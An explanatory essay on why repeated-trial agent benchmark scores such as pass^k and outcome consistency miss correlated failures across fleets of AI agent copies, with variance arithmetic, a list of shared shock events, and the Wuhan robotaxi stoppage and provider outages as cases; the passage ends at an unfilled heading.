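# Why static benchmark consistency scores miss common-shock correlation among AI agents

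## What repeated-trial scores measure, and what a shared event is

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads and changes records, and carries a task through several steps, often without a person approving each step. Language models are partly random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators run each task several times and report how much the results vary. This works well for one agent facing one fixed task. But companies often run hundreds or thousands of instances of the same agent at once, and those instances share a calendar, a news cycle, a set of tools and a model provider. When one of these changes, it changes for every instance.

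A tester gives a customer-support agent the same refund request eight times, resetting the customer database before each run. Seven runs end in the correct refund and one in a wrong refusal, so the tester learns that roughly one attempt in eight at this request fails through chance variation in the conversation. Suppose a thousand instances of the agent are then deployed, and one morning the payments team releases a new refund tool that expects amounts in cents instead of dollars. An instance that misses the change will refund $54 as 54 cents and keep making that error all morning. Most of the other 999 will probably do the same, since they are the same model reading the same tool description. The tester can't tell from the eight runs how many of the thousand would catch the change.

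A *copy* is one running instance of an agent, which shares its model, and usually its instructions and tools, with other instances. The *fleet* is all the copies in use at the same time. The *state of the world* is everything outside the task text that the copies share at a given moment, including the date, the news, tool versions, the model release, the services they call, and physical conditions. A *common shock* is a change in that state that reaches many copies at once and raises their chance of failing, as the switch to cents does. In *contagion*, one copy causes others to fail, for instance by writing a wrong figure into a record that they then read. Unlike a common shock, contagion requires a channel between the copies.

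A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks run in a fixed environment, and a *repeated-trial score* is any score computed from several runs of the same task under the same conditions. Two of these scores, pass^k and outcome consistency, measure most of what evaluators mean when they call an agent consistent.

### pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") along with a benchmark for customer-service agents. In each task, a second language model plays a customer, following a script the agent cannot see, and the agent must handle the request using database tools and a written policy. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one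 final database state is correct. A run succeeds if the database ends in that state and the agent has provided any figures the customer asked for.

pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run each task n times (n has to be at least k), count the successes c, compute

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the ratio is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, it is 15/28, or about 0.54. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and that shortcut runs slightly high on average, which is why the formula counts groups instead. At k = 8 the same task contributes zero.

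(An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance of *at least one* success in k runs. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. A customer on the phone gets one attempt.)

Yao and colleagues state that the customer's script and the database's behaviour stay the same across trials of a task, and that all the variation comes from the sampling of messages by the two language models. They chose this design deliberately, to test whether an agent still reaches the right result when the same customer phrases the same problem differently. A fixed environment is an advantage for that purpose.

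The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline attempts, and its pass^8 in retail was under 25%. More recently, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.69 on a single run and 0.44 at k = 8, but these scores come from a different benchmark and aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

That drop is much smaller than it would be if Opus 5.5 had the same 0.69 chance of success on every task. Its pass^8 would then be 0.69 to the eighth power, or about 0.05. The actual figure of 0.44 means that its failures cluster, with some tasks going right nearly every time and others going wrong nearly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of several hundred business-workflow tasks, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 tasks and in none on 106.

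Rankings can change as k grows. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra scores well above GLM-5.2 on a single run (0.44 against 0.29) but slightly below it at k = 8 (0.13 against 0.16). On the business workflows, Astra instead rises from fifth on single-run success (58.3%) to second on pass^20 (46.9%). Because the same model looks erratic on audits but steady on business workflows, a buyer should be wary of applying a consistency figure from one kind of task to another.

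Some evaluators divide the repeated-trial score by the single-run score to adjust for raw ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench approach to Southeast Asian languages, reports pass^3 divided by single-run success, so a ratio of 1 means the agent succeeds every time on any task it can do. The audit figures give a ratio of 0.78 for Opus 5.5 and 0.50 for Astra.

### Outcome consistency

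An agent that always fails a task has a pass^k of zero on it, and an agent that fails half the time has a pass^k near zero when k is large, although only the first is perfectly predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a score that measures consistency separately from success. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task over repeated runs.

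The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when successes and failures split evenly. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same thing as (2p − 1)². With five runs per task only a few values can occur:

| Successes in 5 runs | p | Outcome consistency | pass^2 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
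| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

Five successes in five attempts give a score of 1, as do five failures. Three successes give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, close to the bottom of the scale. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate that case with an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on the other two.

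Published consistency scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the formula. An earlier preprint estimated variance by dividing by the number of runs minus one. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, that estimate exceeded the supposed maximum whenever the runs disagreed, so the score came out negative and the code clipped it to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 under that version and scores 0.36 now, so consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

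With only five runs per task, the corrected score's scale effectively starts at about 0.2. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin flip on every run would average 0.2, because five flips often split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. Some tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The rest came from the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Where a model allowed it, they set the sampling temperature to zero to remove the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware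 and load on the provider's servers. Deployed agents often run at higher temperatures, so the results may somewhat overstate their consistency.

GAIA's questions are static, but agents answer them using the live web, where pages change. The score pools each task's five runs regardless of when they took place, so any such change would show up as ordinary run-to-run variation.

The Princeton researchers' main finding on consistency is that agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it every time, and that newer models have improved little on this while becoming much more accurate. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. An agent would score 0.84, near the top of that range, if all five runs had the same outcome on three-quarters of its tasks and one run in five differed on the rest. An agent with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.81, and the least accurate agent, at 16.7%,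 scores 0.80, mostly because it fails consistently.

Accuracy and consistency are only loosely related, as two OpenAI models show. On the checked airline tasks, GPT-5.2 has 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its successor, GPT-5.5, has 79.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy is about 19 percentage points higher, but consistency is only about 0.03 higher. Smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of doing a task.

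### What the scores are good for

An inconsistent refund agent treats two customers with the same claim differently, which is unfair to one of them and may expose the company to legal trouble. Catching this before launch requires repeated runs. Repeated runs also distinguish between two agents with the same 60% accuracy. If one fails on the same 40% of tasks every time, its operator can find those tasks and send them to a person, but this isn't possible if the other fails on a different 40% each day. Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring minimum consistency levels before an agent moves from a trial into live service, much as aviation certifies systems before they fly.

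The financial industry is already picking up these measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, proposes a standard document for each agent a bank deploys. The document records the agent's level of autonomy, domain, permitted actions and controls, along with evidence that the agent stays within those bounds. The draft calls for repeated runs in the supporting tests, describes task success across runs and consistency across equivalent inputs as "fairly standard" metrics, and credits Rabanser and colleagues for outlining them.

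Banks increasingly build agents on one shared platform (BNY reports that 20,000 employees build agents on its own). In the same draft, Hsu and colleagues warn that correlated faults, such as a compromised entry in the platform's tool catalogue, "would appear in every agent at once and in none of their Profiles." They propose a separate profile for the platform, which limits what any agent built there can do. If the platform's claim fails, every profile that relies on it becomes void.

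That helps with containment. It helps less with the refund tool that switched to cents, because a copy that refunds 54 cents is taking a permitted action within its limits, and Hsu and colleagues state that the platform profile does not cover the quality of any agent's work. In their example of a coding agent, the profile expires after one month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially. Expiry forces a new test, but it does not provide an estimate of how many copies would have failed together on the day of the change.

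Rabanser and colleagues, who designed the scores, seem aware of these limits. Their first recommendation is for benchmarks that change. A single result from a fixed environment does not show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, and in real deployments databases migrate, tool interfaces change and people revise documents. They want test sets that evaluators can vary on purpose, by renaming fields or introducing new tool versions, and they want evaluators to repeat the tests at regular intervals to catch agents that get worse as conditions change. As a first step, they injected random tool faults into some of their own runs. In a plain-language account in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also ask for re-testing "as models and environments change".

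A pass^8 of 0.44 is the chance that eight runs will all get a job right under the fixed conditions of the test, where random variation in each run is independent of the others. People can misread it as the chance that eight deployed copies will all succeed. Copies working on the morning of the tool change all face the same change, so their failures are no longer independent, however consistent each copy was in the test.

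## The quantity a fixed test set leaves out

The correlation between failures in a fleet of agents depends on how much the fleet's failure rate varies between states of the world, and a fixed test set contains no information about that variation.

### Splitting up the chance of failure

Write p(x, s) for the probability that a copy fails task x when the world is in state s. It has four parts:

p(x, s) = m + a(x) + b(s) + ab(x, s)

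The first part, m, is the average failure probability over all tasks and states. The task effect a(x) is task x's average failure probability over all states, minus m. The state effect b(s) is state s's average failure probability over all tasks, minus m. The interaction ab(x, s), which is one symbol and not a product, is what remains after subtracting the other three parts from the failure probability. Each effect averages to zero.

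Take the refund agent again. Suppose half its tasks are refunds and half are address changes, and the refund tool expects dollars on half of all days and cents on the other half. (No company would put up with this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The copies fail at these rates:

| | Dollars | Cents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Address changes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
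| Average | 10% | 50% | 30% |

So m is 0.3. Refunds have a task effect of +0.2, and the cents state has a state effect of +0.2. Adding both to m gives 0.7 for refunds in the cents state. The actual figure is 0.9, so the interaction is +0.2. It arises because the new tool hurts refunds but not address changes.

Suppose two copies work in the same state, and we score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. We assume there is no contagion, so the two results are independent given the task and state. Their covariance is the probability that both copies fail minus m², which is what that probability would be if the results were independent overall.

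If each copy gets its own randomly chosen task, its chance of failing in state s is m + b(s), because the task effects and interactions average out. Both fail with probability (m + b(s))². The average of this over states is m² + Var(b), so the covariance is Var(b). If both copies get the same task, they also have a(x) and ab(x, s) in common. Both then fail with probability p(x, s)², and the covariance is the whole variance of p:

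Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(ab)

For the refund agent, the covariance is 0.04 with different tasks and 0.12 with the same task.

Var(b) is the *between-state variance*, which measures how much the share of copies that fail differs from one state to another. The *intraclass correlation* is the correlation between the failures of two copies that share a state but not a task. It equals Var(b) divided by m(1 − m), the total variance of a single pass/fail result. For the refund agent, it is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19.

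A tester who gives every copy the same task and counts joint failures will also pick up Var(a), because some tasks are hard regardless of events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tests how much question difficulty affects claims that different language models make the same mistakes, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 72 models. Earlier methods, which allowed for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question, had found strong excess agreement. When the analysis allowed for difficulty too, much of the agreement disappeared and some of it turned slightly negative.

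Some published intraclass correlations for agents measure how consistent an agent is across repeated runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, group runs by task and report the share of variance between tasks, which ranges from 0.304 to 0.774 on the GAIA benchmark. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also groups repeated runs into cells and reports that 39.4% of the variance is between cells. A high value in these studies is desirable because it means the agent gives similar results on repeated runs, but when the groups are states of the world, a high value means that the fleet fails together.

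### What a benchmark in one state can estimate

A benchmark runs all its tasks with the world in a single state, s0. The average failure rate over its tasks estimates m + b(s0), and the differences between tasks estimate the spread of a(x) + ab(x, s0). The data can't separate the two terms in either sum. If a tester ran the refund agent while the tool expected dollars, the agent would fail 10% of refunds and 10% of address changes. The tester would conclude that the agent fails one task in ten and that refunds are no harder than address changes. Both conclusions are true of that state, but over all states the agent fails three tasks in ten, and refunds go wrong five times as often as address changes.

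Var(b) can't be estimated from these results, because a variance describes how several values differ and the benchmark supplies only one value of b(s), already mixed in with m. More data of the same kind can't help. If the agent's behaviour in s0 stayed the same, every possible benchmark result would be exactly as probable whether the agent worked perfectly in the other states or failed completely, so no analysis of the results can distinguish between these cases.

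Jo and colleagues had a similar problem when they analysed only OpenAI's models. The models looked unrelated because the procedure had attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlation appeared once they added other developers' models for comparison. Likewise, in a one-state benchmark, any effect of the state on every copy looks like ordinary task difficulty.

The gap also affects error bars. Suppose s0 is a random draw from the states that deployment brings, and a tester runs M tasks N times each to estimate m. The variance of the estimate is

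Var(b) + [Var(a) + Var(ab)]/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average chance variation of a single run. More runs shrink only the last term, and more tasks shrink the last two. Var(b) stays at full size, and since the tester can't estimate it, the published error bar leaves it out.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) analyzes the task and run terms and shows the effect of confusing them. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the pass rate was 0.4825. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the runs by task gives 0.073, almost three times as much, because repeating the same 20 tasks adds little information about other tasks. The model fixes the environment and sets the covariance between different tasks, where Var(b) would appear, to zero. The paper leaves dependent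 runs to future work.

A similar ceiling appears in real leaderboard data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agent benchmarks rank the underlying models when a model's score also depends on its scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and keeps track of its work). For the nine benchmarks with two or three scaffolds each, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks can't average out the uncertainty from testing only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues separate the effects of models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, but have no term for the date or the state of the world.

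### Two fleets with the same score

In an invented example, two companies each run a fleet of 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy does one task a day. On ordinary days, a copy in either fleet has a 1% chance of failing, whatever the task, so pass^8 for both is 0.99 to the eighth power, or 0.923. Fleet A has only ordinary days, but on one day in 250 a common shock makes 90% of the copies in fleet B fail.

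| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^8 on an ordinary day | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1.36% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a second copy fails on a day when a first one has | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of at least one mass failure in 250 days | practically nil | 63% |

B's average failure rate is 0.996 × 1% + 0.004 × 90%, or 1.356%. Its between-state variance is 0.004 × 0.996 × 0.89², or about 0.0032, where 0.89 is the difference between 90% and 1%. The total variance is 0.01356 × 0.98644, or about 0.0134, so the between-state share is 0.24. The chance of at least one bad day in 250 is 1 − 0.996^250, or 63%. Fleet A has about ten failures a day, and even a day with 30 would come about once in 13,000 years.

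Nobody could tell these fleets apart by running a benchmark on an ordinary day, and 99.6% of B's days are ordinary. If the run fell on the bad day, nine in ten attempts would fail, and the tester would probably suspect the test set-up and rerun everything the next morning.

Spreading the pass^8 test over all of B's days, with each group of eight runs on a single day, would hardly help, since the score would only fall from 0.923 to 0.919. If B's copies failed independently at the same average rate, the score would be 0.897. Bunching the failures together raises the score because it leaves more groups of eight with no failures. The chance that all eight copies fail on the same day shows the difference between A and B much better, at about one in 580 for B and one in ten million billion for A.

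A larger fleet doesn't reduce the problem either. The share of A's copies that fail on a given day has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, which shrinks as the fleet grows. For B, it is about 5.6 points and would be much the same with a million copies. B's 1,000 copies average out bad luck about as well as four independent copies would.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, prove a general form of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model the harm from each copy as a shared shock plus an independent part, and examine the average harm in the worst cases. As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out, but the shared part remains in full. With B's numbers, their formula gives an average of about 37% of copies failing on the worst 1% of days, however large the fleet. For A, the same figure falls towards 1% as the fleet grows. Nagaraj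 and Lee call their numbers illustrative and describe calibration to real deployments as the central open problem. A benchmark in one state can't provide the shock's frequency or severity, which the formula requires.

### Pseudoreplication

To find out how fast maple leaves rot at a depth of one metre in a lake, a researcher puts eight nylon bags of leaves at one spot and measures a month later how much has decomposed. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, considers this satisfactory as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how the rate varies between spots at that depth. If the researcher then puts eight more bags at a single spot ten metres down and a statistical test finds a significant difference, the difference is between two spots. Hurlbert calls it *pseudoreplication* to treat this as a difference between depths, which in this case means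 counting repeats within one condition as independent evidence about many conditions. He found pseudoreplication in 27% of the 176 experimental studies he checked, and in 48% of those that applied inferential statistics.

Eight runs of a refund task in one sandbox can show how consistently an agent performs under that sandbox's conditions, but not how it would perform under others. Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester runs one agent on Monday and its rival on Thursday, with 50 tasks and eight runs of each. That makes 400 results per agent, and a significance test may look convincing. But the data contain only one Monday and one Thursday, so the difference in scores could come from the days rather than the agents.

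Educational testing has a framework for this, called generalizability theory, which Hardy and colleagues used in their leaderboard study. In this framework, a *facet* is a kind of condition that could vary, such as the question or the examiner, and researchers estimate how much error each facet adds. The occasion is the facet that most closely corresponds to the state of the world. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) lists the instability of responses from one occasion to the next as one source of error in ordinary written tests.

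Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls the trouble with measuring under only one condition "the problem of one". In his main example, several raters mark every candidate's essay, but all the candidates write on the same question. The scores can't separate good writers from people who happened to suit that question, so the test looks more reliable than it is. A larger sample doesn't fix this. Averaging the reliability figures from several such studies, each with a different single question, doesn't fix it either, because each study has the same confound. A side study with at least two questions can help, even if it is small. For an agent, that means running some of the tasks in a second state.

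### The same test on different days

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) did vary the time of testing in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. They report that a combination of daily and weekly rhythms accounts for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The highest and lowest values of this combined rhythm differ by 14 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that providers use less computing per answer when demand is high, but they didn't test this explanation.

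The published numbers themselves give reason to doubt that 20%.

 

Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 from chance alone. The rhythm strengths that Tschisgale and Wulff report imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves little room for real differences between hours. A study with only one question also cannot separate b(s) from ab(x, s).

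The most informative part of the series for studying common shocks may be a gap in the data. Technical difficulties stopped data collection for about 24 hours from the morning of October 1, and Tschisgale and Wulff filled in the nine missing time points with the average of the whole series. This does little harm in a search for daily rhythms. But they don't give the cause of the difficulties, and if the problem was with the provider, agents that relied on the service may have failed together that day. The averaged values would hide that failure.

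*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a shorter check in which a GPT-4.1 agent ran the same set-up on five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend and average results were fairly stable, but the averages cover only successful runs. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday. The paper treats these failures as normal fluctuation, which may well be right. Still, a five-day check would include a one-in-250 day only about 2% of the time.

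### Varied tasks as a sample of events

Some large test sets contain many events, because their tasks can involve different dates, tools and outages. Averaging over those tasks also averages over states, but only if the events differ between tasks and someone has recorded which task had which event.

Often the events don't differ between tasks. If every task in a sandbox uses the same tools, calendar and model release, running 500 tasks samples only one state of those shared conditions.

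Suppose instead that each of 250 tasks has its own date, and one task has the date of fleet B's shock. The agent fails that task nine times in ten. In the results, this looks like one hard task and 249 easy ones, and the average pass^8 falls from 0.923 to 0.919. A developer might discard the task as faulty. In deployment, all 1,000 copies reach that date on the same morning. With only one task per state, the variance between tasks is the sum Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(ab), and no analysis can separate the three terms.

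To separate them, a tester needs to run several different tasks in each of several states and label each run with its state. For each pair of different tasks run in the same state, the tester multiplies their deviations from the overall failure rate. The average of these products estimates Var(b). This calculation requires the state labels, so it can't be done for changes in the live web during the GAIA tests.

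A result from Hardy and colleagues supports the designer's instinct about variety. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The same algebra favours spreading runs over many states instead of concentrating them in one.

Even a well-labelled test set reflects its designer's choice of how often each event occurs. If fleet B's shock appeared in a tenth of the test states instead of one in 250, the intraclass correlation would be 0.80 instead of 0.24, even though the agent would be the same. To estimate the correlation in deployment, the tester has to weight the states by how often they occur there, and that information has to come from outside the test.

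### Consistency and failing in unison

Another objection is that consistency scores do reveal common failure, because a very high score is itself a warning sign. If an agent always does the same thing with the same input, a thousand copies of it behave as one agent, and when one fails they all fail.

For a given task in a given state, a perfectly repeatable agent has a p(x, s) of either 0 or 1, so two copies always get the same result. With an erratic agent, some customers avoid the failure by chance. But consistency in one state doesn't determine how often a bad state occurs or how much of the fleet's work it affects.

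Two perfectly repeatable agents, A and B, can both fail 1% of the time on average but in different ways. A always fails the same 1% of tasks, while B succeeds at every task on 99 days in 100 and fails at every task on the remaining day. Both have an outcome consistency of 1 on any day, but the intraclass correlation is 0 for A and 1 for B. On an ordinary day, A has a pass^8 of 0.99 and B has a pass^8 of 1, so a buyer who went by the benchmark would choose B, even though its entire fleet fails at every task about once every 100 days.

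Inconsistent agents can fail together too. An agent that fails 30% of its tasks at random on normal days has an outcome consistency of only 0.16 on those days, but it still fails every task when the payment service is down.

The number of copies a shock reaches also depends on which tasks the fleet is handling. After the switch to cents, a repeatable agent that misses the change gets every refund wrong and every address change right. If refunds are 5% of the fleet's work, 5% of the work fails that morning, and if the fleet handles only refunds, all of it fails. The agent has the same consistency score in both cases.

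## Listing the events that can reach every copy

Measuring between-state variance requires running the agent in several states of the world, so a tester has to choose which ones. It's best to list the events before running any tests, because it's tempting to dismiss an event as unrealistic after seeing the agent fail it.

The list should answer six questions about each event:

- How does it reach the copies?
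- What share of them does it reach?
- How nearly at once does it reach them?
- Can a tester simulate it?
- Can the operator stagger exposure, so that a few copies meet the event before the rest?
- What would count as failure?

Timing and staggering matter because they determine how much damage occurs before anyone notices. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one refund an hour, and staff need two hours to spot a fault and stop the fleet. A faulty refund tool released to every copy at once produces 2,000 wrong refunds, while releasing it to 50 copies first produces 100, or perhaps somewhat more because a smaller fault is harder to spot.

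### The channels

The calendar is the most predictable channel. The year changes at midnight on December 31 for every copy in a time zone. Operators cannot delay the change, but testers can simulate it months in advance by setting a clock forward. An agent that gets the year wrong may miscount a 30-day return window.

News spreads over hours as websites publish it and customers mention it, and it affects only the copies whose tasks depend on it. Testers can plant invented articles in an agent's search results, but the agent may treat a planted article differently from a real story that appears on every site.

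A model or instruction update can reach the whole fleet in minutes. An operator who edits the agent's instructions can easily try the new wording on a few copies first. When the provider changes the model, the operator can stagger the change only if the old version remains available. A staggered update also works as an experiment, because anything else unusual that day affects both the updated copies and the others.

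Changes to a tool or its data, such as the switch from dollars to cents, reach the copies that use the tool. The operator can stagger these changes if it owns the tool, but an outside supplier may make them without warning.

A tester can easily simulate the loss of a shared service by blocking the connection. Defining failure is harder, because no copy can issue a refund while the payment service is down. The tester can instead check whether a copy tells the customer that the money is on its way, or leaves a record half changed.

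Physical events usually affect one region. They can affect robots and cars directly, as when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and Waymo's robotaxis blocked roads. They mostly affect software agents indirectly, through late parcels or a data centre outage.

Content in a shared workspace, such as a wrong figure in a common notes file, reaches each copy when that copy reads it. This can take minutes or days.

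For a refund fleet, the finished list might look like this, with one event per channel:

| Event | Route to the copies | Share reached | How nearly at once | Can a tester simulate it? | Can the operator stagger it? | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New year begins | Clock, dates in records | All | Same minute in each time zone | Yes, with a test clock | No | Return window counted from the wrong year |
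| Maker recalls a product | Web search, customers' messages | Perhaps 5% | Hours | Partly, with planted articles | Hardly | Copy denies the recall or refuses a refund that it requires |
| Provider replaces the model | The model itself | All | Minutes to hours | Yes, with early access | Yes, if the old version stays available | New version gets wrong what the old one got right |
| Refund tool switches to cents | Tool description and replies | Half (those handling refunds) | Same minute | Yes | Yes, if the operator owns the tool | Wrong amount paid |
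| Payment service goes down | Error messages, timeouts | Half | Minutes | Yes, by blocking the connection | No, but a second service may help | Customer hears that a refund went through when it didn't |
| Flood closes a warehouse | Delivery records, customers' messages | One region | Hours | Partly, by editing records | No | Copy promises a delivery that can't happen |
| Wrong figure enters shared notes | Copies read the notes | Those that read the entry | Minutes to days | Yes, by planting the entry | Yes, with separate notes for each group | Copy uses the figure without checking the customer's record |

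The shares are guesses about an invented fleet. A real operator can replace most of them with counts from its own logs.

### The Apollo Go stoppage

Apollo Go is the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service. Its cars aren't language-model agents, but like copies of an agent, they are nearly identical and depend on common services. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 vehicles were affected, and the police cited a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made people reluctant to get out. Police reported no injuries.

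The share of cars affected is uncertain because the number driving that evening is unknown. Smy, writing for the Australian site CarExpert, reports that Apollo Go had around 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan. About a tenth stopped if all of them were driving, or a quarter if only 400 were. The list should give a range in such cases.

The cause is even less clear. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car attributed the problem to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the same outlet that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's July commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents this explanation as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were, but it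 cites no official source.

On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By September 5, Baidu had not disclosed the cause, and no official findings seem to have been published. Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026) summarizes an August earnings call in which Baidu's managers mentioned "operational adjustments" in some Chinese cities and a systematic review of robustness, but the summary gives no cause.

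This leaves other operators unsure which row of their own lists the event belongs in. A lost connection, a bad software release and a corrupted map file could each stop a hundred cars. Releasing software to a few cars first would limit the damage from a bad release but wouldn't help with a lost connection.

Wuhan also shows why the definition of failure has to cover the whole fleet. Stopping may be a reasonable precaution for one car that has lost contact with its operator, but a hundred cars stopping on main roads can block a city's traffic. A test that scores each car separately could pass all hundred, so the list needs a fleet-level limit, such as no more than five cars stopped in traffic lanes at once.

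China's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechNode. Under the draft, a car designed to drive without human intervention may not rely on remote assistance to do the driving, the trade site Global China EV reports. Testers can check this by cutting the connection while the car is moving.

The help line may have been a second shared service under strain. One passenger needed more than 20 calls to get through, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), although another, quoted by FintecDaily, reached an agent in well under a minute. Operators often plan to hand difficult cases to a person, and they staff for ordinary days. If 1% of a fleet of 1,000 copies normally needs help at any moment, ten people are enough, but they can't handle 500 requests at once. The hand-over to staff therefore deserves its own row.

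The official response affected far more cars than the fault did. Apollo Go's entire Wuhan service stopped, and cars returned to three districts only in August. China also suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The suspension kept every robotaxi company from adding cars or entering new cities, including Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, whose services were running normally. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the authorisations were back in force by late July. An order to stop therefore belongs on the list too, because it can take every copy out of service for months, including copies that never failed.

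### The outages of September 3

On September 3, 2026, several AI providers had problems. That evening, Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, reported problems with fifteen OpenAI services, and the status pages for Anthropic's Claude and the chatbot Grok also showed problems. Google's status page showed no problems with Gemini, but the outage-tracking site Down Detector had hundreds of user reports about it.

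Lyon gives no common cause, and coincidence in time does not prove one. How much a coincidence suggests depends on how often each provider has trouble anyway. If three providers each had some trouble on one day in ten, independently of one another, all three would have trouble on the same day about once in three years. At one day in five, it would happen about three times a year. (These rates are invented, but an operator can count the real ones from the providers' status histories.)

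In the Wuhan case, a hundred cars got stuck at once. If cars rarely get stuck, independent faults would almost never cause this, so the number alone is evidence that something linked the cars, though it doesn't show what the link was.

Several mechanisms could link AI providers. For example, they might depend on the same network or cloud company, or users who lost one service might move to another and overload it, which would be contagion between providers. Lyon reports no evidence for either mechanism.

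An operator can add a row for two providers failing together without knowing the cause. A company that uses Claude and keeps an OpenAI model in reserve would have been in difficulty on September 3 whether or not the two outages were related. The cause matters for estimating how often providers will fail together again. A reserve model from the same provider may offer even less protection, since Claude's status page listed problems across its Mythos, Fable and Opus models.

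### Common shock or contagion

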